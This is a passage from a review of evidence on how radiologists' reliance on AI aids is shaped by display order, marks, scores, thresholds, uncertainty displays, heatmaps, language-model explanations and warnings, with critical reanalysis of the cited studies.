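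Concurrent help from people seems to involve a similar trade-off. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* describes a British lung screening trial in which radiologists reviewed nodules a radiographer had identified, then searched for others. Their average reading time fell from 9.1 to 7.2 minutes and their sensitivity rose from 78% to 91%, but false-positive detections rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a review of lung screening studies, likewise found that concurrent AI raised trained radiologists' sensitivity and generally lowered their specificity.

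Both groups in Fogliato and colleagues' study averaged about 190 seconds per image, although the researchers had expected the two-step procedure to be slower. Those who answered before seeing the AI's output still rated it less helpful for their speed, at 2.5 out of 7 compared with 4.2 in the other group. Radiologists who feel that an aid slows them down may stop using it, even if their measured reading time is the same.

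Differences between readers can matter as much as the display. In a study reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), AI reduced chest CT reporting times by 25% for thoracic radiologists but only 2.6% for general radiologists. The researchers suggest that familiarity with the software and its fit with the workflow may explain the difference. In a randomised trial of 911 adults in Seoul, AI did not shorten chest CT reading times, according to AuntMinnie's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time*.

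Singh and colleagues warn that trainees who always see the output from the start may never learn to find nodules without it. They suggest mixing concurrent display with periods of second-reader display or unaided reading, but they did not test whether this preserves skill.

A clinic can keep the unaided first reading and limit the extra work by reopening only the cases that the AI flags. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a British study that used this approach, with senior readers reviewing the flagged cases. They reviewed 1,345 examinations (12.4% of the total), recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. About 90% of the reviews took no longer than a routine reading, which averages 59 seconds. At 59 seconds each, the reviews would have taken about 22 hours in total, or two hours for each additional cancer found.

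## How marks, scores and thresholds change reading

The senior readers in GEMINI reopened only the examinations that the AI flagged, so their workload depended on how suspicious an image had to look before the software flagged it. Every computer aid needs such a cutoff, called a threshold. Designers also choose whether a finding appears as a box, a message, a symbol or a number, and this choice can change readers' decisions even when the aid's findings stay the same.

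### Boxes and saved results

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested whether showing readers the location of an AI finding helps them, and whether they respond differently if they believe the AI's result will stay on file. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest radiographs four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. Half of the patients had lung cancer.

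The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, a sham AI labelled each image "normal" or "abnormal". The researchers made it miss four cancers and label eight healthy patients abnormal, and its labels were the same in all three sessions. They told the radiologists that the results would be saved for two of these sessions and deleted for the other. In one of the "saved" sessions, a box also outlined the suspicious region on every image labelled abnormal.

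One radiologist saw through the cover story, so the analysis includes only the other five. The table gives their error rates on the 12 cases with wrong labels.

| Session | Cancers missed (4 cases) | False alarms (8 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result saved, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result saved, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong labels increased errors in all three AI sessions, although the increase in false alarms with the box was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). The differences between the AI sessions are less certain. The box significantly reduced only missed cancers, and deleting the result significantly reduced only false alarms.

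Five readers and four cancers make only 20 readings per session, so the box improved just two or three readings. The box also never appeared on these cancers, so it is odd that it helped with them. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved the radiologists effort on the other images and left them more attention for these. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the images for the fourth time, so practice could also explain the improvement.

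The researchers suspect that radiologists think it is legally safer to agree with an AI whose result is on record. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment gave a similar reason for following up marks they doubted. Nobody could sue the participants in either experiment, so the effect might be larger in a hospital. However, deleting the AI's output would also make mistakes harder to investigate.

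### Definite and tentative messages

A mark drawn on a mammogram attracts the eye and can cover tissue. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the mark with a message beside the image. They ran four experiments with 152 students. Each student judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer the researchers had added. The simulated aid correctly flagged 20 of these cancers and wrongly flagged 90 of the 270 normal images.

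In two experiments, a message appeared only when the aid reported a cancer. It read "Cancer Present" in one and "Cancer Likely" in the other. In the remaining two, every image had a message, which read "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" when the aid reported no cancer.

The students still relied on the aid without the mark. Overall, they missed more cancers when the aid failed to report one and raised more false alarms when it wrongly reported one. They also missed more cancers when every image had a message, perhaps because "Cancer Absent" is more reassuring than a blank space.

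The effect of a warning's certainty is harder to interpret. Patterson and Kunar measured over-reliance as how much more often students missed cancers without a warning than with one. This gap was larger for "Cancer Present" than for "Cancer Likely", yet students missed the fewest cancers overall when "Cancer Present" appeared only on suspicious images. The gap can shrink because readers search unflagged images more carefully or because they ignore correct warnings.

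The second possibility fits one of the experiments. When "Cancer Likely" appeared only on suspicious images, students missed a larger share of the cancers with this warning than of those without it. The researchers could not explain this, and it did not happen when every image had a message. They recommend testing the message "Cancer Present", shown only on suspicious cases, with medical readers. None of the students read images without an aid, so the experiments cannot show whether any message was better than none.

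### Larger marks and higher numbers

A later version of the R2 ImageChecker drew larger marks where it found stronger evidence of cancer. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) examined how eight British screening readers responded to these marks. The readers recorded what they saw before looking at the marks. The table shows how often they recalled women, by the type and size of the largest mark. All the cancers in the table had a mark in the right place.

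| Largest mark | Normal cases recalled | Cancers recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Mass, small | 5% (14 of 275) | 71% (17 of 24) |
| Mass, large | 10% (19 of 197) | 94% (49 of 52) |
| Calcium, small | 3% (2 of 72) | 79% (11 of 14) |
| Calcium, large | 45% (5 of 11) | 68% (13 of 19) |

Gilbert and colleagues found that readers were more likely to recall women whose images had larger marks, except for cancers that showed up as specks of calcium. This doesn't establish that size influenced the readers, because the software drew larger marks on tissue that looked more suspicious. Readers might have recalled the same women if all the marks had been the same size, and the study had no comparison group that saw such marks.

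In *Suspicious minds*, Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020) tracked the eyes of volunteers who searched computer-generated images for clusters of calcium specks. The volunteers could ask to see the computer's marks, each of which had a confidence value from 1 to 100 and a colour from yellow to red. The researchers assigned the values of false marks at random, so the area under a high-value false mark looked no more like a real cluster than the area under a low-value one.

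Volunteers were more likely to accept false marks with higher values. They typically accepted 68% of the false marks they opened and 87% of the true ones. When a click brought up no mark, they reported a cluster there only 1% to 4% of the time. The aid did not clearly change their overall performance. Sensitivity was 67.3% without it and 65.7% with it, and false positives per image went from 0.26 to 0.22.

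In a second experiment, Du-Crow and colleagues added a score from 1 to 10 for the whole image. Showing the scores made volunteers spend more time on high-scoring images and less on low-scoring ones. False positives rose by more than a third on images that scored above 7. The score influenced these errors mainly where there was no mark. Where there was one, volunteers followed its confidence value and largely ignored the image score.

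Some of this reaction to the image score was unjustified. The researchers gave each score from 1 to 7 to one image with a cluster and six without, so an image that scored 7 was no more likely to contain a cluster than one that scored 1. Yet volunteers made more false positives on images that scored 5, 6 or 7 than when they read without the score. Only scores of 8 and above indicated a higher risk, with 28 clusters in the 34 images that scored 10.

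### Choosing a threshold

A threshold turns a score into a yes-or-no answer. The software in the Danish study *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* scores suspicious regions in each view and uses the highest score for the whole examination. It flags the examination if that score reaches the threshold, so one high-scoring region is enough.

Lowering the threshold adds false marks but leaves fewer cancers unmarked. The invented example below compares two thresholds for the same aid, used on 1,000 women, 10 of whom have cancer.

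| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 9 | 7 |
| Healthy women flagged | 291 | 43 |
| Risk of cancer if flagged | 3% | 14% |
| Cancers not flagged | 1 | 3 |
| Healthy women not flagged | 699 | 947 |
| Risk of cancer if not flagged | 0.14% | 0.32% |

Raising the threshold makes a flag almost five times as credible, but it more than doubles the risk of cancer in a woman the aid does not flag. The difference matters most to a reader who is already suspicious. Suppose a reader thinks a woman has a 20% chance of cancer, and then sees that the aid has not flagged her. By Bayes' rule, the reader should lower the estimate to about 3% with the low threshold and 7% with the high one. A reader who recalls every woman with a risk above 5% should therefore drop the suspicion in the first case and keep it in the second. (This assumes the aid is no more likely to miss this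 cancer than any other.)

With a high threshold, a larger share of the marks readers check turns out to be useful, so they may come to trust the aid in general, including when it marks nothing. With a low threshold, they see so many false marks that they may learn to dismiss them all, as many did with CAD. Gilbert and colleagues set their version of CAD to mark about 85% of masses and 98% of calcium deposits, with 2.5 false marks per case.

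Any choice of threshold involves a judgment about how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader* used 30.44, the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. At that threshold, the AI missed 29 of 105 women with cancer and flagged 349 of 4,893 negative mammograms. This method gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same value as a percentage point of specificity, which in these data treats one missed cancer as about as bad as 47 false alarms. A clinic that considers a missed cancer worse than that would need a lower threshold.

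Products also differ in how readily they flag an image. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* tested three products on the same chest radiographs and found between 0.065 and 0.147 false positives per examination. A radiologist who switches products may see more than twice as many false marks, and habits learned with the first product may not suit the second.

Even a very low threshold would miss some cancers. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an aid that scores examinations from 1 to 10 gave the lowest score to 26 of 1,254 cancers. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* covered nearly 100,000 Norwegian examinations. In that study, 90% of screen-detected cancers received the maximum score of 10, compared with only 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had not detected at screening. Some of the interval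 cancers were probably not visible yet.

### Readers who drift towards the AI's threshold

An aid can shift radiologists' own thresholds. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three breast radiologists assessed 758 Swedish screening mammograms without AI, then again with it at least six weeks later. Two of them read each mammogram, and they discussed any that either had flagged. Half of the women had been diagnosed with cancer within two years of the mammogram, but the radiologists did not know the proportion.

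The AI gave a yes-or-no answer for each examination, along with scores and marks. Its threshold was 40 out of 100, chosen in an earlier study to match the average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening. The table also includes the decisions other radiologists made when the women were originally screened.

| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
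| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Even without AI, the study radiologists recalled far more women than the original radiologists had. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually realised that cancer was common and unconsciously became more willing to recall women. That would be sensible, because a doubtful shadow is more likely to be cancer when half the women have it. But part of the drop in specificity may have come from the study radiologists not knowing about earlier biopsies and symptoms, as the original radiologists had.

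With AI, both measures moved towards the AI's own values. When the radiologists changed an answer, it was almost always from positive to negative. The first reader (a role that two of them shared) made 66 changes in that direction and two in the other, and the second reader made 102 and four. About two-thirds of the changes to negative were correct. Nearly all the changes to negative involved weak suspicions, which the radiologists had scored 3 on a five-point scale, and they rarely gave up stronger ones.

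After the discussions, the radiologists recalled 71 fewer healthy women with AI than without it. They also missed 39 cancers they had previously detected, and found 16 they had previously missed. Everyone used the AI in the second session, so some of the change could have occurred because the radiologists were more reluctant to recall women on a second reading. The average time for the two readings of an examination fell from 21 to 13 seconds.

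Whether this drift does harm depends on where the clinic uses the AI. In ordinary screening, radiologists already read with a specificity close to the AI's, so its answers should not change their threshold much. The risk is greater if a clinic uses AI to select high-risk examinations and then shows radiologists yes-or-no answers based on the usual threshold. Cancer would be much more common in these examinations, but the AI's answers would lead radiologists to read as if cancer were rare.

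### Why a score of 87 need not mean an 87% chance of cancer

According to *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection*, mammography aids commonly give scores from 1 to 10 or from 0 to 100. Scores on the 0-to-100 scale may only rank images by how suspicious they are, even though they look like percentages. If a developer halved every score and the threshold, the aid would flag the same women, but a score of 87 would become 43.5.

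Even calibrated scores are accurate only for patients like those in the calibration data. Suppose a developer calibrates an aid on a set in which half the women have cancer, so that 87% of the women who score 87 have it. The odds of cancer are 1 to 1 in the whole set and 87 to 13, or 6.7 to 1, at that score, so a score of 87 multiplies the odds by 6.7.

Suppose a clinic uses the aid in the earlier screening example, where 60 of 10,000 women have cancer. The odds before the score are 60 to 9,940, or about 0.006 to 1. Multiplying them by 6.7 gives about 0.04 to 1, which is a 4% chance of cancer. The chance of cancer at a score of 87 is therefore very different here, even though the software and the image are the same.

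High scores in real data also correspond to a lower risk of cancer than they appear to. In *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*, 20 of the 50 lesions that scored 75 or more (40%) were cancer, even though radiologists had already judged every lesion suspicious enough to biopsy. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* reports that slightly under 90% of screening mammograms with scores in the top 5% do not represent cancer.

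A reader who takes such scores literally will recall too many women, or will learn from experience that the scores are too high and start to discount them. A clinic could recalibrate the scores on its own patients, so that the aid in the example would display 4% rather than 87. That is more accurate, but some readers might dismiss 4% as a small risk even though it is more than six times the average for women in the screening programme.

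### Displays of uncertainty

A score near the middle of the scale does not show how reliable the AI is for that kind of image. Some researchers therefore want aids to show uncertainty too. Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, and her colleagues presented such a display at the 2026 annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. It puts each mammogram into one of three zones. In two, the AI's positive or negative prediction is reliable. In the third, radiologists are advised to rely on their own assessment.

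*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports average sensitivity of 95% with this display, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without assistance. Specificity did not differ significantly. The researchers seem to have tested readers using the display, not only the algorithm, because they compared it with unassisted reading and Bahl called for "larger reader studies". Hall does not give the number of readers or cases, or make clear whether "standard AI" means the software alone or radiologists using it.

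The test set must have contained far more cancer than a screening clinic sees. Without assistance, 66.4% of negative results were correct, so about a third of the mammograms that readers called normal came from women with cancer. In the earlier screening example, it was about one in 600. The large gain in sensitivity is promising, but it could be much smaller in a clinic.

Advice to ignore the AI in uncertain cases probably explains little of the gain. Suppose readers found every cancer in the two reliable zones and 61.7% of those in the uncertain zone, the same rate as without assistance. They could have reached 95% sensitivity only if no more than about 13% of the cancers were in the uncertain zone. Most of the improvement would then have come from readers following the AI where it was reliable. Alternatively, the warning may have made them more suspicious of uncertain cases.

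Several of the same researchers had described a way to set such zones in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). A clinic decides how often positive and negative predictions must be correct. The method then finds two thresholds that meet these targets and leaves cases that score between them to a radiologist. The researchers applied the method to two commercial mammography aids and compared the zones with radiologists' assessments, but did not show the zones to readers.

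At the strictest setting, which allowed no cancer in the data to fall into the negative zone, the aid with better overall accuracy cleared 167 of 1,000 patients and the other cleared 290. A clinic that mainly wants reliable negative results might therefore prefer the aid with lower overall accuracy. But finding no cancers among 290 patients is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, and the researchers chose the threshold using those same patients, so some cancers could well fall into the negative zone when a clinic uses the aid on other patients.

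An AI can also be wrong when its uncertainty is low. Researchers in the Netherlands tested a plan in which radiologists would read only the mammograms on which the AI was uncertain. They applied it to more than 40,000 past examinations and did not show readers the AI's uncertainty. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that the plan would have cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recall or cancer detection rates.

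The AI was more accurate when its uncertainty was low, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96, compared with 0.87 for the uncertain examinations. But AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a 52-year-old woman with ductal carcinoma in situ whose mammogram no radiologist would have read under the plan, because its score of 30 was too low for a recall and counted as certain. In the original screening, one radiologist judged her breast normal and the other found it suspicious, and she was recalled only after a further review.

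## Whether explanations reduce the bias

Radiologists can use a measure of uncertainty to judge how far to trust the AI on a given image, but it doesn't show them what to check in the image. Developers add explanations for that purpose, usually a heatmap that colours the areas that most influenced the AI's answer. A radiologist who sees that the AI responded to a harmless fold of skin can reject that answer. But a bright patch over breast tissue might make a wrong answer look well founded.

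### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

The most common method is Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and 20 of them used it. It works as follows:

1. The image passes through the layers of a neural network. The last convolutional layer, which still keeps track of position, produces a stack of coarse grids. Each grid records how strongly one learned feature, such as a certain kind of edge, appears in each part of the image.
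2. The software picks one output, such as the score for "malignant", and calculates how much that score would change if the values in each grid rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient.
3. It averages the gradients over each grid, which gives every feature a single weight.
4. At each position, it multiplies each feature's value by its weight and adds up the results. Negative totals become zero.
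5. It enlarges the finished grid to the size of the image and colours it.

Suppose a network has only two features, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. At a point in the image where their values are 4 and 1, the heat is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Where their values are 1 and 3, the total is 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.1, and because this is negative, the heat is set to zero.

The map shows where the network responded, but not what it responded to or why that raised the score. The addition in step 4 discards those details, which a radiologist would most want to know. A heat of 1.8 could come from a spiky edge, bright specks or a metal clip left by an earlier biopsy, and the colour would be the same.

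The colours also have no fixed meaning. *An interpretable ultrasound-based deep learning system for early breast cancer* rescaled its heatmaps to run from 0 to 1, so the colours showed only relative strength. If software does this for each image separately, the spot with the highest value is bright red even when the AI's estimated probability of cancer is low. A cancer that the AI missed may have no colour, leaving the reader in the same position as when a mark is missing.

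A heatmap that highlights the right area does not show which features of that area the model used. *Different BI-RADS breast cancer diagnosis using MobileNetV1 and vision transformer* reports that heatmaps highlighted masses and clusters of calcium, and concludes that the model's predictions rest on medically relevant patterns. But a network could respond to a mass because it is bright, without using its shape, which matters more to a radiologist.

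Radiologists can also find a correct heatmap puzzling. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, the AI responded mostly to the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue, while radiologists concentrated on the lesion. The heatmap alone did not improve their accuracy, but adding a display of the AI's certainty improved it by 2.8%.

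### Heatmaps and altered BI-RADS categories

The most favourable result for heatmaps comes from an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammographic examinations, half of which showed cancer, without AI, with AI, and with AI plus Grad-CAM heatmaps (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*).

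In the study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers moved 30% of the AI's BI-RADS-like recommendations by one category, making them wrong but still plausible, and did not tell the radiologists. That gave 60 altered cases per reader, or 360 readings in each AI condition. In half of these readings, the radiologist saw the recommendation before deciding, and the researchers counted how often the radiologist followed it (automation bias). In the other half, the radiologist saw it after deciding, and the researchers counted how often it led the radiologist to abandon a correct first answer (anchoring).

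| Readers | Wrong advice shown first | Wrong advice shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Low experience (2), no heatmap | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Medium experience (2), no heatmap | 36.7% | 35.0% |
| High experience (2), no heatmap | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| All six, no heatmap | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 33.9% (61 of 180) |
| All six, with heatmap | 17.8% (32 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

The medium group's rates are calculated from the totals, assuming the three groups read equal numbers of altered cases. When the advice came first, heatmaps lowered the rate of biased decisions among the least experienced readers from 41.7% to 20.0%. The most experienced readers still made biased decisions in about one in six altered cases. On the unaltered cases, accuracy was 86.2% without AI and 90.1% with AI and heatmaps.

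The order of the sessions could explain some of this improvement. AuntMinnieEurope describes the three conditions as sequential and lists the heatmaps last. If every radiologist followed that order, they had read the mammograms twice before they saw a heatmap, and had spent a whole session with an AI that was wrong in at least three cases out of ten. The gap of at least a month between sessions would help them forget individual mammograms, but they may well have remembered that the AI was unreliable.

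The size of the improvement is uncertain too. In the raw counts for advice shown first, the odds of following it fell from 65:115 to 32:148, an odds ratio of 0.38. The researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for other factors, gives 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.71. An odds ratio of 0.56 would lower the rate of following the advice from 36.1% to about 24%, a reduction of about a third, compared with about half in the raw counts. For advice shown second, the odds ratios are 0.41 in the raw counts and 0.61 after adjustment.

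This gap is odd, because adjustment should change little when the same readers judge the same cases in both conditions. The adjusted interval is also narrower than the one calculated from the raw counts, which is roughly 0.24 to 0.62 even if every reading is independent. The model may have been fitted to more of the readings or used a different definition of bias. Both calculations favour heatmaps, but the adjusted one is the safer estimate of how much they helped.

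The rate at which radiologists followed the altered advice overstates its influence, because radiologists often disagree by one BI-RADS category and some would have chosen the advised category anyway. The anchoring rate can understate the bias, because it divides by all 180 readings, including any in which the first answer was already wrong and there was no correct view to overturn. Some changes of category would also have made no difference to the patient's care.

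Each experience group had two readers. When the advice came first, the most and least experienced groups differed by seven decisions out of 60, a difference that a single reader could account for. Pesapane and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration that the bias can be changed, and say that it does not estimate how common the bias is in screening.

### A biased model and a choice of explanations

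A much larger experiment found that explanations gave clinicians almost no protection against a biased model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is systematically biased, meaning that its errors follow a pattern. For example, a model might have learned to suspect pneumonia in anyone very old.

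The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, each saw nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations based on the chest X-ray and 231 to see the predictions alone. Two cases without AI provided a baseline (Physician's Weekly, 2023).

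Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw a biased model's predictions. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that accuracy with the biased model was 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Together, these figures imply a baseline of about 73%, so explanations recovered about two of the 11 points lost.

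The type of explanation can also matter. In a 2022 study, 220 American physicians judged the eight chest X-ray cases from the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, with a simulated AI that was again wrong on two of them. Most of the physicians were still in training, and 132 were radiologists. Some saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the diagnosis, while others saw a typical example of the suggested disease beside the patient's X-ray.

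| Measure | Box on the X-ray | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on the advice when it was right | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on the advice when it was wrong | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The difference in accuracy was significant only when the advice was right. In those cases, boxes helped radiologists only when the AI's stated confidence was low, and helped the other physicians only when it was high.

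Boxes also led physicians to agree with the AI sooner, whether or not it was right. The researchers call this "simple trust", meaning reliance without verification, but a physician who recognises a correct diagnosis at a glance would also score highly on this measure. Ratings of the AI's usefulness did not differ significantly between the two types of explanation, so the physicians may not have noticed the boxes' influence.

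If the accuracy figures hold, boxes gain 7.5 points when the AI is right and lose 2.5 when it is wrong, so they would produce more correct diagnoses overall with any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time. An experiment that measured only overall accuracy would favour boxes and miss that they made physicians quicker to accept errors. This experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind was better than none. Radiologists also prepared the explanations to look like those of a good AI, and a real model's heatmap might look less convincing.

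### Written explanations

Large language models can explain a diagnosis in words and give reasons that a heatmap leaves out, but those reasons may sound convincing even when they are false. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw GPT-4's answer in a different form: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

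| Form of advice | GPT-4's top diagnosis correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Advice followed when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 65% | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps radiologists recognise and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong advice as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a plain answer.

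Some of the gain from step-by-step reasoning came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned this way. When the researchers kept only the cases on which all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant benefit. The benefit remained in another analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. Step-by-step reasoning may also have made radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained errors, they followed the diagnosis in 94.0% of cases, compared with 81.2% for the plain answer.

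Wrong diagnoses did the most harm when they were presented as a ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. However, GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong for seven patients in the list format and four in the step-by-step format, so the comparison between the formats is partly a comparison of different patients.

Less experienced readers may be easier to persuade. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), residents chose the right management for breast patients in 84.0% of assessments when a language model's risk estimate was right and in 67.3% when it was wrong. Diagnostic accuracy fell sharply among early-stage residents but stayed stable among advanced ones. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*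 describes an experiment in which people without medical expertise judged images of moles. Every type of explanation made them more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. Explanations from language models were especially persuasive.

### More checking or more credibility

An explanation protects readers if it prompts them to check the image again. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. Fifty-six medical students and doctors looked for fluid around the lungs on 24 chest X-rays, with AI advice that was wrong on six. Half of them could open an "evidence card", which named a region to inspect and the signs to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. The card had no heatmap or confidence score.

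When the advice was wrong, participants with the cards looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 times without them. They also spent 5.1 seconds looking at the X-ray instead of 4.3. But they rejected the wrong advice only slightly more often, a difference of about nine decisions out of 168, which could easily be due to chance.

The table compares this result with the others by the share of judgements in which wrong or biased advice did not mislead the reader. Each experiment measured this share differently.

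| Experiment | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pesapane and colleagues, advice first | 63.9% | 82.2% |
| Pesapane and colleagues, advice second | 66.1% | 82.8% |
| Han and colleagues | 51.2% | 56.5% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning | 69.4% | 69.6% |

The readers' skill may partly explain why the Milan result stands out. Breast radiologists can judge what else a coloured area on a mammogram might be, whereas many hospital clinicians would find this harder on a chest X-ray. But skill cannot explain everything, because written reasoning did not protect the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, and in Milan the least experienced readers improved the most. The Milan radiologists also had hundreds of readings in which to learn that the AI made mistakes, while Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians saw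 only nine patients.

Whether an explanation reduces the bias also depends on whether it makes the error visible. If the AI flags a skin fold as possible cancer, the heatmap colours the fold and a radiologist can dismiss the finding. But if the AI finds the right lesion and misclassifies how dangerous it is, the heatmap may look just like a correct one. Similarly, *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of AI used to assess how far cancer has spread, found that one type of explanation let readers verify individual lesions but not the logic by which the AI had assigned the stage.

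Heatmaps should therefore have helped little in Milan, since changing a category by one step doesn't move the lesion. But the heatmaps may have come from the original model, while the researchers altered only the category. If so, the two might have clashed, for example when a strongly coloured mass had a reassuring category. In a real error, the same calculation produces both, so they would probably clash less often. The experiment may therefore have made errors easier to notice than they would be in a clinic.

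Explanations probably do more to prevent false alarms than missed cancers. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions with AI help. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without them. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain must have come from specificity, which would have been about 77% with explanations and 68% without. This fits the earlier evidence that specialists can judge a false mark better than a missing one.

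An explanation can also raise confidence without leading to any checking. One radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said a heatmap "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw". That confidence is justified only if the heatmap would have looked different had the AI been wrong. Researchers could test this by giving some readers a placebo, such as a plausible heatmap unrelated to the AI's calculation. If those readers resisted errors as well as readers with real heatmaps did, the benefit would come from looking again, not the map's content.

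Most research has measured clinicians' trust in computer aids rather than their resistance to the aids' errors. Ud Din and colleagues found that explanations increased clinicians' trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong output, and two of these found a benefit. In one of the other four, clinicians accepted 86% of deliberately wrong classifications. In another, more detailed explanations of a breast cancer aid made 28 clinicians less accurate.

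The review also describes an experiment with the same sequence of conditions that AuntMinnieEurope lists for Milan. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, and their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and a heatmap. The last increase was not significant. When a hospital used AI with Grad-CAM heatmaps in its emergency department, the 45 physicians there did not change their diagnoses.

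In both studies that found better resistance to errors, the explanations were designed to counter automation bias. One used "frictional" AI, which is meant to make an answer harder to accept without thought, and the other gave clinicians contrasting explanations to judge between.

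## Whether warnings and training help

Heatmaps and thresholds are features of the software, whereas training tries to change the reader. The word covers at least four different things:

- warning readers that the aid can fail
- showing them the errors it typically makes
- giving them feedback on cases in which they and the aid disagreed
- having them practise without it

Researchers have tested warnings most directly. There is much less evidence on the other three approaches, so a department that wants to train its readers has to rely largely on proposals.

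### Warning readers that the aid can fail

The laboratory behind Kunar's display-order experiments published three more experiments in 2023, on warnings. Each had 40 untrained participants from the same University of Warwick pool. Half read instructions describing the benefits of CAD, and the other half read about its drawbacks. Both groups then judged mammograms with simulated marks, which were right and wrong as often as in the display-order experiments.

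| Experiment | Images with a mass | Instruction about costs | Result compared with the "benefits" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | The marks can make you miss a cancer | No significant difference |
| 2 | 50% | The marks are often wrong, so ignore them | Fewer misses when the mark was in the wrong place; fewer false alarms on marked normal images |
| 3 | 10% | Same as in experiment 2 | Fewer false alarms on marked normal images; no significant difference in misses |

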